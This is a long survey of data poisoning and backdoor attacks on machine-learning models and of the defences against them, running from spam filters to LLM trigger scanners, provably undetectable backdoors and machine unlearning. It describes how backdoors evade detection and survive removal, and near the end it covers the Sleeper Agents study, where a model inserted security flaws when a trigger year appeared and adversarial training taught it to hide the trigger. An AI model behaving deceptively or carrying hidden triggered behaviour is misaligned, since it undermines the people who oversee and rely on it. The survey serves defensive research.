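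Availability attacks are much easier to notice because they cause errors on ordinary inputs. Even the weakest dictionary attack made SpamBayes misplace 18% of legitimate mail. If the errors were independent, someone who received 20 legitimate emails a day would have a 2% chance of losing none in a day. As Nelson and colleagues point out, people rarely look in their spam folders, so the victim might first hear of the problem from someone waiting for a reply.

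Many attacks fall between these extremes. Measuring the error rate separately for each class helps detect some of them, such as the stickers on stop signs, but not a focused attack on a single email that hasn't arrived yet.

### Searching the training data

The simplest way to check training data is to look at it. If 1% of the emails in an inbox belong to a dictionary attack, someone who opens 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and an email of 98,000 unconnected words is hard to mistake for normal mail. Rarer poison is much harder to find this way. Chen and colleagues hid 57 pictures of people in sunglasses among about 600,000. A developer who looked at 1,000 random pictures would have a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 57, and would need to look at about 7,300 for a 50% chance. Checking all the pictures of the targeted person would work much better, but the developer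 wouldn't know which of the 1,283 people to check.

#### Testing the effect of each email

Nelson and colleagues automated the search with a method they called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It judges an email by what happens when the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing collection as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and a second on the same 20 plus the new email.
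3. Count how many more of the 50 validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five different random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new email if the average increase in errors is large.

The training set is deliberately small. One email among 21 has a visible effect, while the effect of one among 10,000 could easily disappear.

The researchers tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between the two figures therefore caught every attack email without flagging ordinary spam.

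Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that this test was preliminary. With no false alarms among 120 messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The test also used spam for comparison, so it doesn't show whether RONI would reject an unusual but legitimate email, such as a long legal document. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also fairly small. If an attacker divided the dictionary among many shorter emails, each would do less harm, and some might fall below the cut-off.

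RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary ones. A dictionary email makes the filter worse at classifying almost all mail, including the 50 validation emails. A focused email mainly affects the one message the attacker wants to block, which has not arrived yet. A company that expected bids could add a mock bid to the validation set, but it would have to guess which message the attacker wanted to block.

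The method was also practical only for models that train quickly. Checking 10,000 emails means training at least 50,000 small filters. That is easy when training consists of counting words, but not with a neural network that takes days to train.

#### Voting among small models

A detector of abnormal network traffic has a similar problem if its training traffic already contains attacks. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) assumed that any particular attack would appear only for a short time. They divided 300 hours of recorded traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, called a micro-model, on each. A worm active for six hours could corrupt at most three of the 100 micro-models.

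The micro-models then voted on each packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. If *L*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when micro-model *i* considers a packet abnormal and 0 otherwise, the packet's score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In one version all the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> were equal, and in another each weight was the number of packets its micro-model had trained on. Cretu and colleagues removed packets that scored above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest. With equal weights, a worm that had corrupted three micro-models would score 0.97 and be removed at almost any threshold.

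They tested this on traffic to three of their servers, using two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both look for unusual sequences of bytes.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected without cleaning | Attacks detected with cleaning | False alarms without cleaning | False alarms with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
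| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

The attacks were real, targeted web forum software, and were already in the recorded traffic. Nobody had planted them to mislead the detector, but Anagram learned them as normal and then missed every later instance. An operator who trained it on ordinary traffic in 2008 could therefore have accidentally produced a badly poisoned detector, and the low rate of false alarms would have made it seem to be working well.

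The 100% figures need some caution because Cretu and colleagues chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection and could count only attacks they knew about. An attack that both they and the detectors missed would not appear in the table. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.10% meant about 775 false alarms on the first server's test traffic, compared with 99 real attack packets.

Voting also depends on most of the micro-models being clean. When the researchers put one attack packet into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, while its false-alarm rate stayed about the same or fell slightly. A patient attacker could do the same by sending the packet every few hours. The Boiling Frog attack also lasts for weeks, but the researchers did not test it. Cretu and colleagues proposed that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker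 would have to corrupt many sites at once.

#### Getting past common filters

A less demanding form of data sanitisation, available throughout the period, is to delete examples that look unusual. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five versions, which included deleting examples far from the average of their class, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that a first model fitted badly. Despite these defences, 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

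The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. The target was a linear support vector machine. Only programs checked the data, and Koh and colleagues noted that a human expert might have found some of the poisoned examples odd.

None of the older attacks tested got past the same defences. Deleting unusual examples would therefore probably have stopped many of the attacks published before 2016, but developers could not have relied on it against an attacker who expected it. Even then, a rise in the error rate to 24% would have shown up on a clean test set.

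### Spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse

Detecting backdoors required different checks, because backdoors don't change the error rate and their examples may look ordinary to a simple filter. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed looking for poisoned examples in the network's internal values instead of in the raw data. When a network processes a picture, its last hidden layer produces a list of numbers that summarises the features it detected. Two pictures with the same label may have very different lists if the network classified one by the face and the other by the sunglasses.

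To find such a difference, a developer takes all the training examples with one label and computes the list **r**<sub>i</sub> for each. The developer then subtracts the average and finds the direction **v** in which the lists are most spread out, as in the PCA traffic detector. Each example gets the score

$$s_i = \big((\mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)^2$$

Poisoned examples leave a "spectral signature" if they cause most of the spread in the network's internal representations of a class. The developer scores each example by how far it lies from the class average along the direction of greatest spread, deletes the examples with the highest scores, and trains the network again.

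Whether poisoned examples stand out depends on their share of the data. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and their average lies a distance Δ from that of the clean ones, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction and Δ is 6, a 10% share of poison raises the variance to about 4.2, which stands out. A share of 0.5% raises it only to about 1.2, and in real data a harmless difference, such as that between indoor and outdoor photographs, could easily cause a larger spread. The sunglasses pictures that Chen and colleagues added were roughly a tenth of those under the target's name, so this kind of check might well have found them.

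Spectral signatures require the training data. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the finished network and some clean inputs. The idea is that a trigger is a shortcut, since a small mark is enough to turn a picture of anything into the attacker's class. For each class *t*, a program searches for the smallest change that has this effect:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\,x + m\,p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

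Here *p* is a pattern, and the mask *m* sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of the picture *x*. The first part of the formula is small if the network *f* puts the altered pictures in class *t*, and the second part penalises large masks.

The program then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose the sizes for the ten digits are 10, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74. The median is 60.5, and the median absolute deviation, the measure ANTIDOTE used, is 5.5. After the usual scaling, the smallest mask is about six deviations below the median, and no other mask is more than two deviations from it. The developer would suspect a backdoor leading to the digit with the smallest mask, and that mask would show roughly what the trigger looked like.

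The search is suited to finding small triggers that work on any picture. It is less likely to pick out a pattern spread faintly over the whole image, because that pattern needs a large mask. It may also find nothing if the attacker used five copies of one person's photograph, because no single change would then make the model identify everyone as the target.

Most of the mathematics needed for both methods was available in 2012. PCA was standard, and Biggio and colleagues were already using gradients to search for harmful inputs. But researchers had not yet described backdoors in neural networks, so developers had no reason to combine these tools.

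IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began work in 2020 on a programme to find hidden backdoors, or trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes searching for the trigger as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters was faster and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones. Methods that worked for images often failed for text.

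The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from unpoisoned data and that someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. A scanner that finds such a shortcut has found a real fault but not an attack, which makes it hard to say what counts as a false alarm.

### Scanners for language models

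Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model, because a program can alter a picture gradually, but a prompt either contains a word or doesn't. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers. The developer also doesn't know what the backdoor does, whereas an image network with ten classes leaves only ten possibilities to try. Reese and colleagues considered detection in large language models an unsolved problem.

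Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, reduced the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works roughly as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and records how the model continues. It does this with 510 different combinations of settings. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
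2. It looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal reply. It also changes the model's attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. If the candidate trigger fills the first *X* of *N* positions and the prompt fills the rest, the scanner computes

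$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where *Ā*<sub>ij</sub> is the average weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. With a real trigger this tends to be low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

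*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 models, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would still raise no false alarms 88% of the time, and one that flags 20% would raise none about one time in 18.

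The difference matters when scanning a public library of models. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would find 88 of the 100 with backdoors and raise 999 false alarms, so more than 90% of its warnings would be wrong.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needed no example of the trigger and no knowledge of what it did. But they assumed that the attacker had added the backdoor through fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one learned from 250 documents in a much larger body of training text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and that their method is mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases and has no formal guarantee.

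A backdoor triggered by a manner of writing may not show up in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one triggered by writing that showed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the poisoned model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment used shorter outputs and fewer settings than the Microsoft scanner, so it tested the scanner's premise rather than the scanner itself.

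Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering backdoor triggers*, also looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

#### Reading the parameters without running the model

Khilar's own method compares a fine-tuned model with the original model it came from. Subtracting one set of parameters from the other shows what the fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, a program measures how strongly the change affects the early layers' response to that token. Most of this has nothing to do with backdoors, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to strengthen similar responses. Khilar therefore compares each token's value *s* with its values in several clean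 fine-tuned versions:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that token in the clean versions. If the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method should rank part of that phrase first. In this case it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top token from Khilar's method was part of the trigger. In a detection test, the method flagged every backdoored model and none of the six clean ones, but six is too few to rule out even a high false-alarm rate. The largest model in the main test had about 360 million parameters. In the models Khilar used to develop the method, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, far more than many attackers would need.

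The method failed completely against an attacker who trained the model to keep this measurement low. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't change. But this attack required altering the training procedure, which someone who could only slip examples into another person's training data could not do.

In Khilar's survey of other methods, one detector also did worse on larger models. It separated poisoned from clean add-on parameters perfectly in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 in models with 7 billion. Random guessing would score 0.5.

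A developer can also watch a model in use instead of trying to find its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal values have scored above 0.99 on the same scale at detecting when a backdoor takes effect. Researchers had built the models for those tests, and the classifiers might do worse on a different model or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid them.

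### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Some backdoors can defeat every practical check. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can tell the corrupted model from an honest one. If *h* is an honestly trained model and *h̃* a corrupted one, then for every efficient test *A*,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\big|$$

must be negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved two main results, which make different assumptions about what the investigator can see.

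If an investigator can submit inputs to a model but cannot see its parameters, an attacker can add a backdoor that the investigator cannot detect. This is possible for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The attacker builds in a program that checks part of each input for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the program changes the model's answer. The investigator would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the corrupted model differs from the original.

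The second result allows the investigator to see all the parameters and the training data. It covers a narrower class of models, one of which is random Fourier features, a method from 2007. Such a model computes

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The program draws the vectors **g**<sub>i</sub> at random, and training sets only the weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. A malicious trainer instead draws the vectors so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. That reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the model's decision. Anyone who could tell these vectors from honestly drawn ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar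 result for another simple type of network under a different assumption.

In both cases, the attacker controls the training or delivers the finished model. In the second, the training data can be clean, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A stranger who sends emails to a spam filter or uploads pictures to a website can't choose those numbers or insert a signature checker. The results are therefore relevant to developers who used networks trained by others, but they don't directly cover data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted through data would probably be detectable with methods like spectral signatures. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) likewise notes that poisoning affects a model only indirectly and can leave visible traces in its internal values.

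Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason. Suppose that a secret rule *V* decides which inputs set off the backdoor, and that the attacker conveys this rule to the model only through the labels of a set of examples *S*. After training, anyone can test whether the backdoor fires on a given input *x*. This test defines a new rule,

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

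where *B* is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack worked, the new rule agrees with *V* on almost every input. Training has therefore learned the secret rule from the examples. A defender who had as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn it too. Conversely, if a rule is as hard to learn as a cryptographic key, training won't learn it either and the backdoor won't work.

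This removes one way of hiding a backdoor, but it would not have been much help to a developer in 2012. The proof assumes the defender already has inputs that set off the backdoor, correctly marked, which a developer who suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a separate problem from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attacks that use specially computed inputs instead of relying on labels alone.

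### Checks available in 2012 and in 2026

The middle column of the table lists checks that were possible in 2012, whether or not developers used them.

| Type of attack | In 2012 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack, or other poison that causes many errors | Users' complaints, a clean test set, RONI | The same checks |
| Focused attack on one email | RONI missed it; the intended recipient might ask about missing mail | Still difficult unless the defender can guess the target |
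| Attacks present briefly in training traffic | Voting among micro-models | The same check |
| Gradual poisoning over many weeks | Comparison with an old model, at the cost of more false alarms; robust methods such as ANTIDOTE | The same checks; some newer detectors are harder to poison gradually |
| Computed poison that raises the overall error rate | A clean test set; deleting unusual examples stopped several known attacks | A clean test set; deleting unusual examples can fail against an informed attacker |
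| Backdoor in an image network, planted with false labels | Looking through the pictures of each class | Spectral signatures if the training data is available; a search for the trigger if only the network is |
| Backdoor in a language model with a fixed phrase as its trigger | No comparable models existed | Scanners, which found most examples in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Backdoor in a language model with a trigger based on meaning | No comparable models existed | No reliable method of finding the trigger |
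| Backdoor planted by whoever trained the model | No specific check | Scanners find some; for certain simple models, no efficient check can work if standard cryptographic assumptions hold |

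## Experiments in removing what a model has learned

A developer who detects poisoning still has to find the poisoned examples, remove their influence from the model, and check that it is gone. Retraining on cleaned data handles only the removal. Any poisoned examples the developer missed will affect the retrained model too. Retraining also requires the original data, which a developer who downloaded a finished network never had. Most experiments on removal start from a complete list of the poisoned examples, so they show what is possible once someone has found them all.

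### Subtracting an email from a spam filter

Removal is easiest when a model consists of counts. In the SpamBayes example, a rare word occurred in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails, and 100 attack emails raised its raw spam score from 0 to 0.83. After the attack, the filter stores 100 as the number of spam messages containing the word and 5,100 as the total number of spam messages. To remove one attack email, the developer subtracts one from both numbers and does the same for every other word in that email. Once all 100 are removed, the numbers are 0 and 5,000, and the word's score is 0 again. The filter is then identical to one never trained on the attack emails, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the inbox.

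The result is much worse if the developer finds only some of the attack emails. The word's score is still 0.71 after 50 of the 100 are subtracted, and 0.33 after 90 are, because the first few copies of a rare word raise its score the most. Retraining the filter on the same partly cleaned inbox would give exactly the same scores.

### Taking one point out of a support vector machine

The boundary of a support vector machine (SVM) depends on the weights of the examples nearest to it, and these weights depend on one another, so an example can't be removed by simply subtracting its count. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, Cauwenberghs and Poggio (2001) nevertheless showed how to remove a single example exactly. They wanted to estimate a classifier's error rate by leaving out each example in turn, but their procedure can also remove poisoned examples.

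It lowers the unwanted example's weight α<sub>c</sub> to zero in small steps. After each step, the margin support vectors, which lie exactly on the edge of the margin, must adjust their weights and the offset *b* to stay there. In the notation used for the 2012 attack on SVMs, the changes satisfy

$$\sum_{j \in S} Q_{ij}\, d\alpha_j + y_i\, db = -Q_{ic}\, d\alpha_c \;\;\text{for each } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, d\alpha_j = -y_c\, d\alpha_c$$

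Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved nearly the same equations to find the most harmful example. They moved the example and kept its weight fixed, whereas removal keeps the example in place and reduces its weight.

Suppose that each email has one feature, with legitimate emails at 1 and 2 and spam at 6 and 7, and that the penalty for errors is high enough for the SVM to fit every example. The boundary lies halfway between the nearest emails of each class, at 4. An attacker adds an email at 4 that the user labels as spam, and the boundary moves to 3. Removal then works like this:

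1. The attacker's email starts with a weight of 0.5. As the program lowers this to 0.25, the boundary moves from 3 to 4 and the margin widens until the spam email at 6 lies on its edge.
2. The email at 6 now becomes a margin support vector. The program recalculates its equations to include it.
3. As the weight of the attacker's email falls from 0.25 to 0, the weight of the email at 6 rises from 0 to 0.125. The boundary stays at 4.

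This is the classifier that training without the attacker's email would have produced. The spam email at 7 lies beyond the margin and has a weight of 0, so it does not affect the classifier, and deleting an example like it changes nothing.

Exact removal is possible because an SVM's loss is convex, so the best boundary doesn't depend on the order in which the program processed the examples. Cauwenberghs and Poggio used the method on data sets of up to several thousand examples. The method stores a table that grows with the square of the number of margin support vectors, which limits its use on larger data sets. Few practitioners seem to have known about it in the years that followed.

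### Rewriting a learner as a set of sums

Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, extended subtraction to many other learning algorithms. They called the process machine unlearning, a term that now covers any method of removing the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. Their approach places a small number of sums between the data and the learner:

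$$\mathrm{Learn}\left(\sum_i g_1(x_i, y_i),\; \ldots,\; \sum_i g_m(x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Each function *g* turns an example *x*<sub>i</sub> and its label *y*<sub>i</sub> into a number. In a spam filter, one function might return 1 for every spam message and 0 for every legitimate one, so that its sum is the number of spam messages. The developer saves the sums with the model. To forget an example, a program subtracts that example's *m* numbers from the *m* sums and runs the final calculation again, without using the rest of the data.

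Many algorithms need several rounds, and the sums in each round depend on the result of the previous one. One is k-means, which sorts examples into groups by repeatedly calculating the centre of each group and reassigning every example to the nearest centre. For these algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the unwanted example from the sums of the final round and let the algorithm continue from there. Removing one example among thousands usually changes the final state only slightly, so a few more rounds are enough. An SVM has only one possible final state, so the result is the same as retraining would produce. For k-means, the result is one that retraining could have produced from some choice of starting centres.

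#### Four systems

Cao and Yang tried this on four programs. LensKit was a recommendation system that several websites used to suggest films, books and conferences. Zozzle detected malicious JavaScript, the code that runs in web pages, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had adopted its algorithms. Zozzle was not public, so they used an independent re-implementation. The other two were a filter for spam on social networks and PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files.

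For LensKit they reproduced an attack on users' privacy. They poisoned the other three themselves, in the laboratory, and then removed the poison.

| System | Malicious items caught before the attack | After poisoning | After removal | Time to retrain | Time to remove one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 4 min 56 s | 45 s |
| Zozzle (re-implemented) | 93.1% | 37.8% | 93.1% | 26 hours | 0.99 s |
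| Social network spam filter | 99.1% | 17.6% | 98.5% | 30 min | 0.02 s |
| PJScan | 81.5% | 46.2% | 81.5% | 0.157 s | 0.156 s |

Adapting each program took between 21 and 302 lines of code, less than 1% of the total. The speed-up was about 95,000-fold for Zozzle and 84,000-fold for the spam filter. PJScan ran no faster because its data set contained only 65 files, and starting and closing the program took most of the time. Its calculation did shrink, from 42 rounds to an average of 2.4.

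Those large speed-ups are for removing a single example, and a poisoning attack involves many. The attack on Zozzle added malicious scripts with five planted features. There were roughly 14,000 of these scripts, equal to about 10% of the training set. At just under a second each, removing them would take nearly four hours, which is about seven times faster than retraining. The attack on the spam filter poisoned 1.75% of more than a million posts, and removing those would take about seven minutes, compared with thirty for retraining. Cao and Yang acknowledged that the advantage shrinks as more examples have to be removed, and calculated that retraining Zozzle would be faster once the developer had to remove more than 63% of its data.

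Their method also covers feature selection, which Xiao and colleagues had found easy to disrupt. Zozzle chose its features using counts of how many malicious and harmless scripts contained each one. Subtracting a poisoned script from those counts can remove a feature the attacker planted and restore one it displaced. Cao and Yang use the term "lineage" for everything a system derives from an example, and argue that a repair must reach all of it. In a spam filter, the lineage can include labels on other people's mail. If a poisoned filter sends a genuine email to the spam folder and later trains on it as spam, subtracting the attacker's emails leaves that wrong label in place.

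#### Where the sums do not fit

The spam filter did not fit the scheme because it used a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Removing one example can change an early question and therefore every question below it. Cao and Yang switched to another tree-building algorithm and trained the filter further on the poisoned examples with their labels reversed. The repaired filter classified 99.4% of test posts the same way as the original, unpoisoned filter.

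That is good enough for most purposes, but measuring agreement on ordinary test posts misses the same problems that measuring accuracy does. Exact subtraction doesn't need this kind of check, because the arithmetic guarantees the result for every input.

Cao and Yang treated finding the poison as a separate problem. They suggested that an alert operator might notice a drop in spam detection and investigate, which would work for attacks as damaging as theirs. They expected their approach to speed up almost any algorithm that works in rounds, including gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, though none of the four systems used a neural network.

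### Why subtraction fails in a neural network

A program usually trains a neural network on small batches of examples. After each batch *B*<sub>t</sub>, it changes all the parameters *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w_t; B_t)$$

The number η sets the size of the step. The change depends on both the batch and *w*<sub>t</sub>, the parameters after training on all the earlier batches.

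Suppose a toy model has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn. The examples are 8, which an attacker has planted, and then 2 and 4.

| Training data | Start | After the poisoned 8 | After the 2 | After the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the poisoned example | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Without it | 0 | No step | 1 | 2.5 |

The poisoned example raised the parameter by 4, but each later step halved its influence, leaving only 1 at the end. A developer who had recorded the original change and subtracted it at the end would get −0.5 instead of the correct 2.5.

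In the toy model, it is easy to calculate how much of an early change survives, because every step halves the influence of earlier ones. In a network with millions of parameters, the amount that survives depends on all the later batches and on the parameters at each point, which the early change has altered. No stored number reflects only one example. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning* that methods existed for tracing a prediction back to particular training examples, but they needed a lot of computation and did not show how to reverse an example's effect on the parameters.

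The training program picks the starting parameters and the order of the examples at random, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. This means a developer can't check a repair by comparing the network's parameters with those of a clean copy. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning as successful if the procedure produces each possible network with the same probability as training without the example would. Inspecting a single network can't show whether this condition holds, so it has to be established from the training procedure.

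Resuming training from the final state, as Cao and Yang did with SVMs, doesn't solve the problem either. An SVM reaches the same boundary wherever training starts, but a network can settle in many different states, and one that starts from poisoned parameters may keep the backdoor.

### What retraining costs

The sure way to remove known examples from a neural network is to retrain it from scratch without them. In the early 2010s, this was slow but practical. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that their network AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. A research group that found poisoned examples in its data could have retrained a network like this within a week.

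Retraining from scratch takes far more computation for large language models. Meta reported about 31 million hours of processor time for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters. AlexNet had taken fewer than 300 hours, on much slower chips. DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, took about 2.8 million hours, which its developer priced at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. A developer retraining such a model would also have to repeat the later stages of training that turn it into a usable assistant.

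The time needed for retraining therefore does little to explain why poisoning was hard to reverse in 2012. Someone with the training data and a list of the bad examples could reverse it in days at most, and often in seconds. Usually people lacked the list, or they lacked the data because the network had come from somebody else.

### Splitting the data to limit retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the cost by preparing for deletions in advance. Their method, called SISA, has four parts:

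1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, so that an example can influence only one model.
3. Within each shard, introduce the data in slices, and save the model's parameters before each new slice.
4. Let the models vote on each new input.

If an example turns out to be bad, the developer restores the parameters saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there without the example. This removes the example's influence completely but requires some extra storage.

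With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining at removing eight examples from a model of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster at removing 18 from a model that read house numbers in photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On the much larger ImageNet collection, SISA was only 1.36 times faster at removing 39 examples, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses. At that ratio, retraining AlexNet would have taken about four and a half days instead of six.

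Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop on complex tasks to about two percentage points by starting from a network already trained on other images. But a backdoor in that network could affect all 20 models.

SISA was designed for people who ask a company to delete their personal data, and its inventors said explicitly that they did not consider poisoning. The difference matters because an attacker usually plants many examples. If *K* bad examples fall at random into *S* shards, the expected share of shards that the developer has to retrain is

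$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

| Bad examples | Share of 20 shards affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 57, as in one of the sunglasses attacks | 95% |
| 250, as in Souly and colleagues' language models | Almost 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that dividing the data into shards saves time only when the number of deletions is less than three times the number of shards, or 60 in this case. Slices still help a little above that number.

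A developer who expected poisoning could divide the data differently. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant in which a company that knows which users are most likely to request deletion arranges their data so that it can be removed faster. Similarly, a mail service could put each source or each month of mail into its own shard. An attack from one source would then affect one model, which the others might outvote even before anyone discovered the problem.

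### Pruning and fine-tuning

Developers who can't retrain have tried to remove backdoors from finished networks. The linear classifier that learned to call a marked 7 a "1" shows why this can be difficult. Only marked pictures affect *v*, its weight on the corner pixel, so fine-tuning on clean pictures leaves *v* unchanged, however long it lasts, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. Two other repairs do work. The developer can set *v* to zero, which doesn't change how the classifier labels clean pictures because *v* plays no part in classifying them. Or, if the developer knows the trigger, they can mark some 7s, label them correctly, and train on them until *v* is too small to matter.

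Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights or whole units to zero. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removed units that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor often depends on them, and then fine-tuned the remaining network. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that clean inputs also use, but fine-tuning is then more likely to change those units.

The tests covered three attacks from earlier research, each with and without an attacker who expected pruning. In most cases, the combined method completely removed backdoors meant to produce one particular wrong answer. It reduced the success rate of a traffic-sign attack that aimed for any wrong answer from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for pruning. Those remaining rates are still dangerous, but the results show that a developer with a finished network and some clean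 data can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

A 2024 experiment on language models was more discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

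In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' test prompts but kept the backdoor. Training that removes only the visible bad behaviour makes a later check more likely to pass, so it affects the third step of repair as well as the second.

The experiment shows that backdoors can survive these treatments, not that they always do. The researchers controlled the training, unlike an outsider who plants documents on the web. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

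### Seven methods given all the poison

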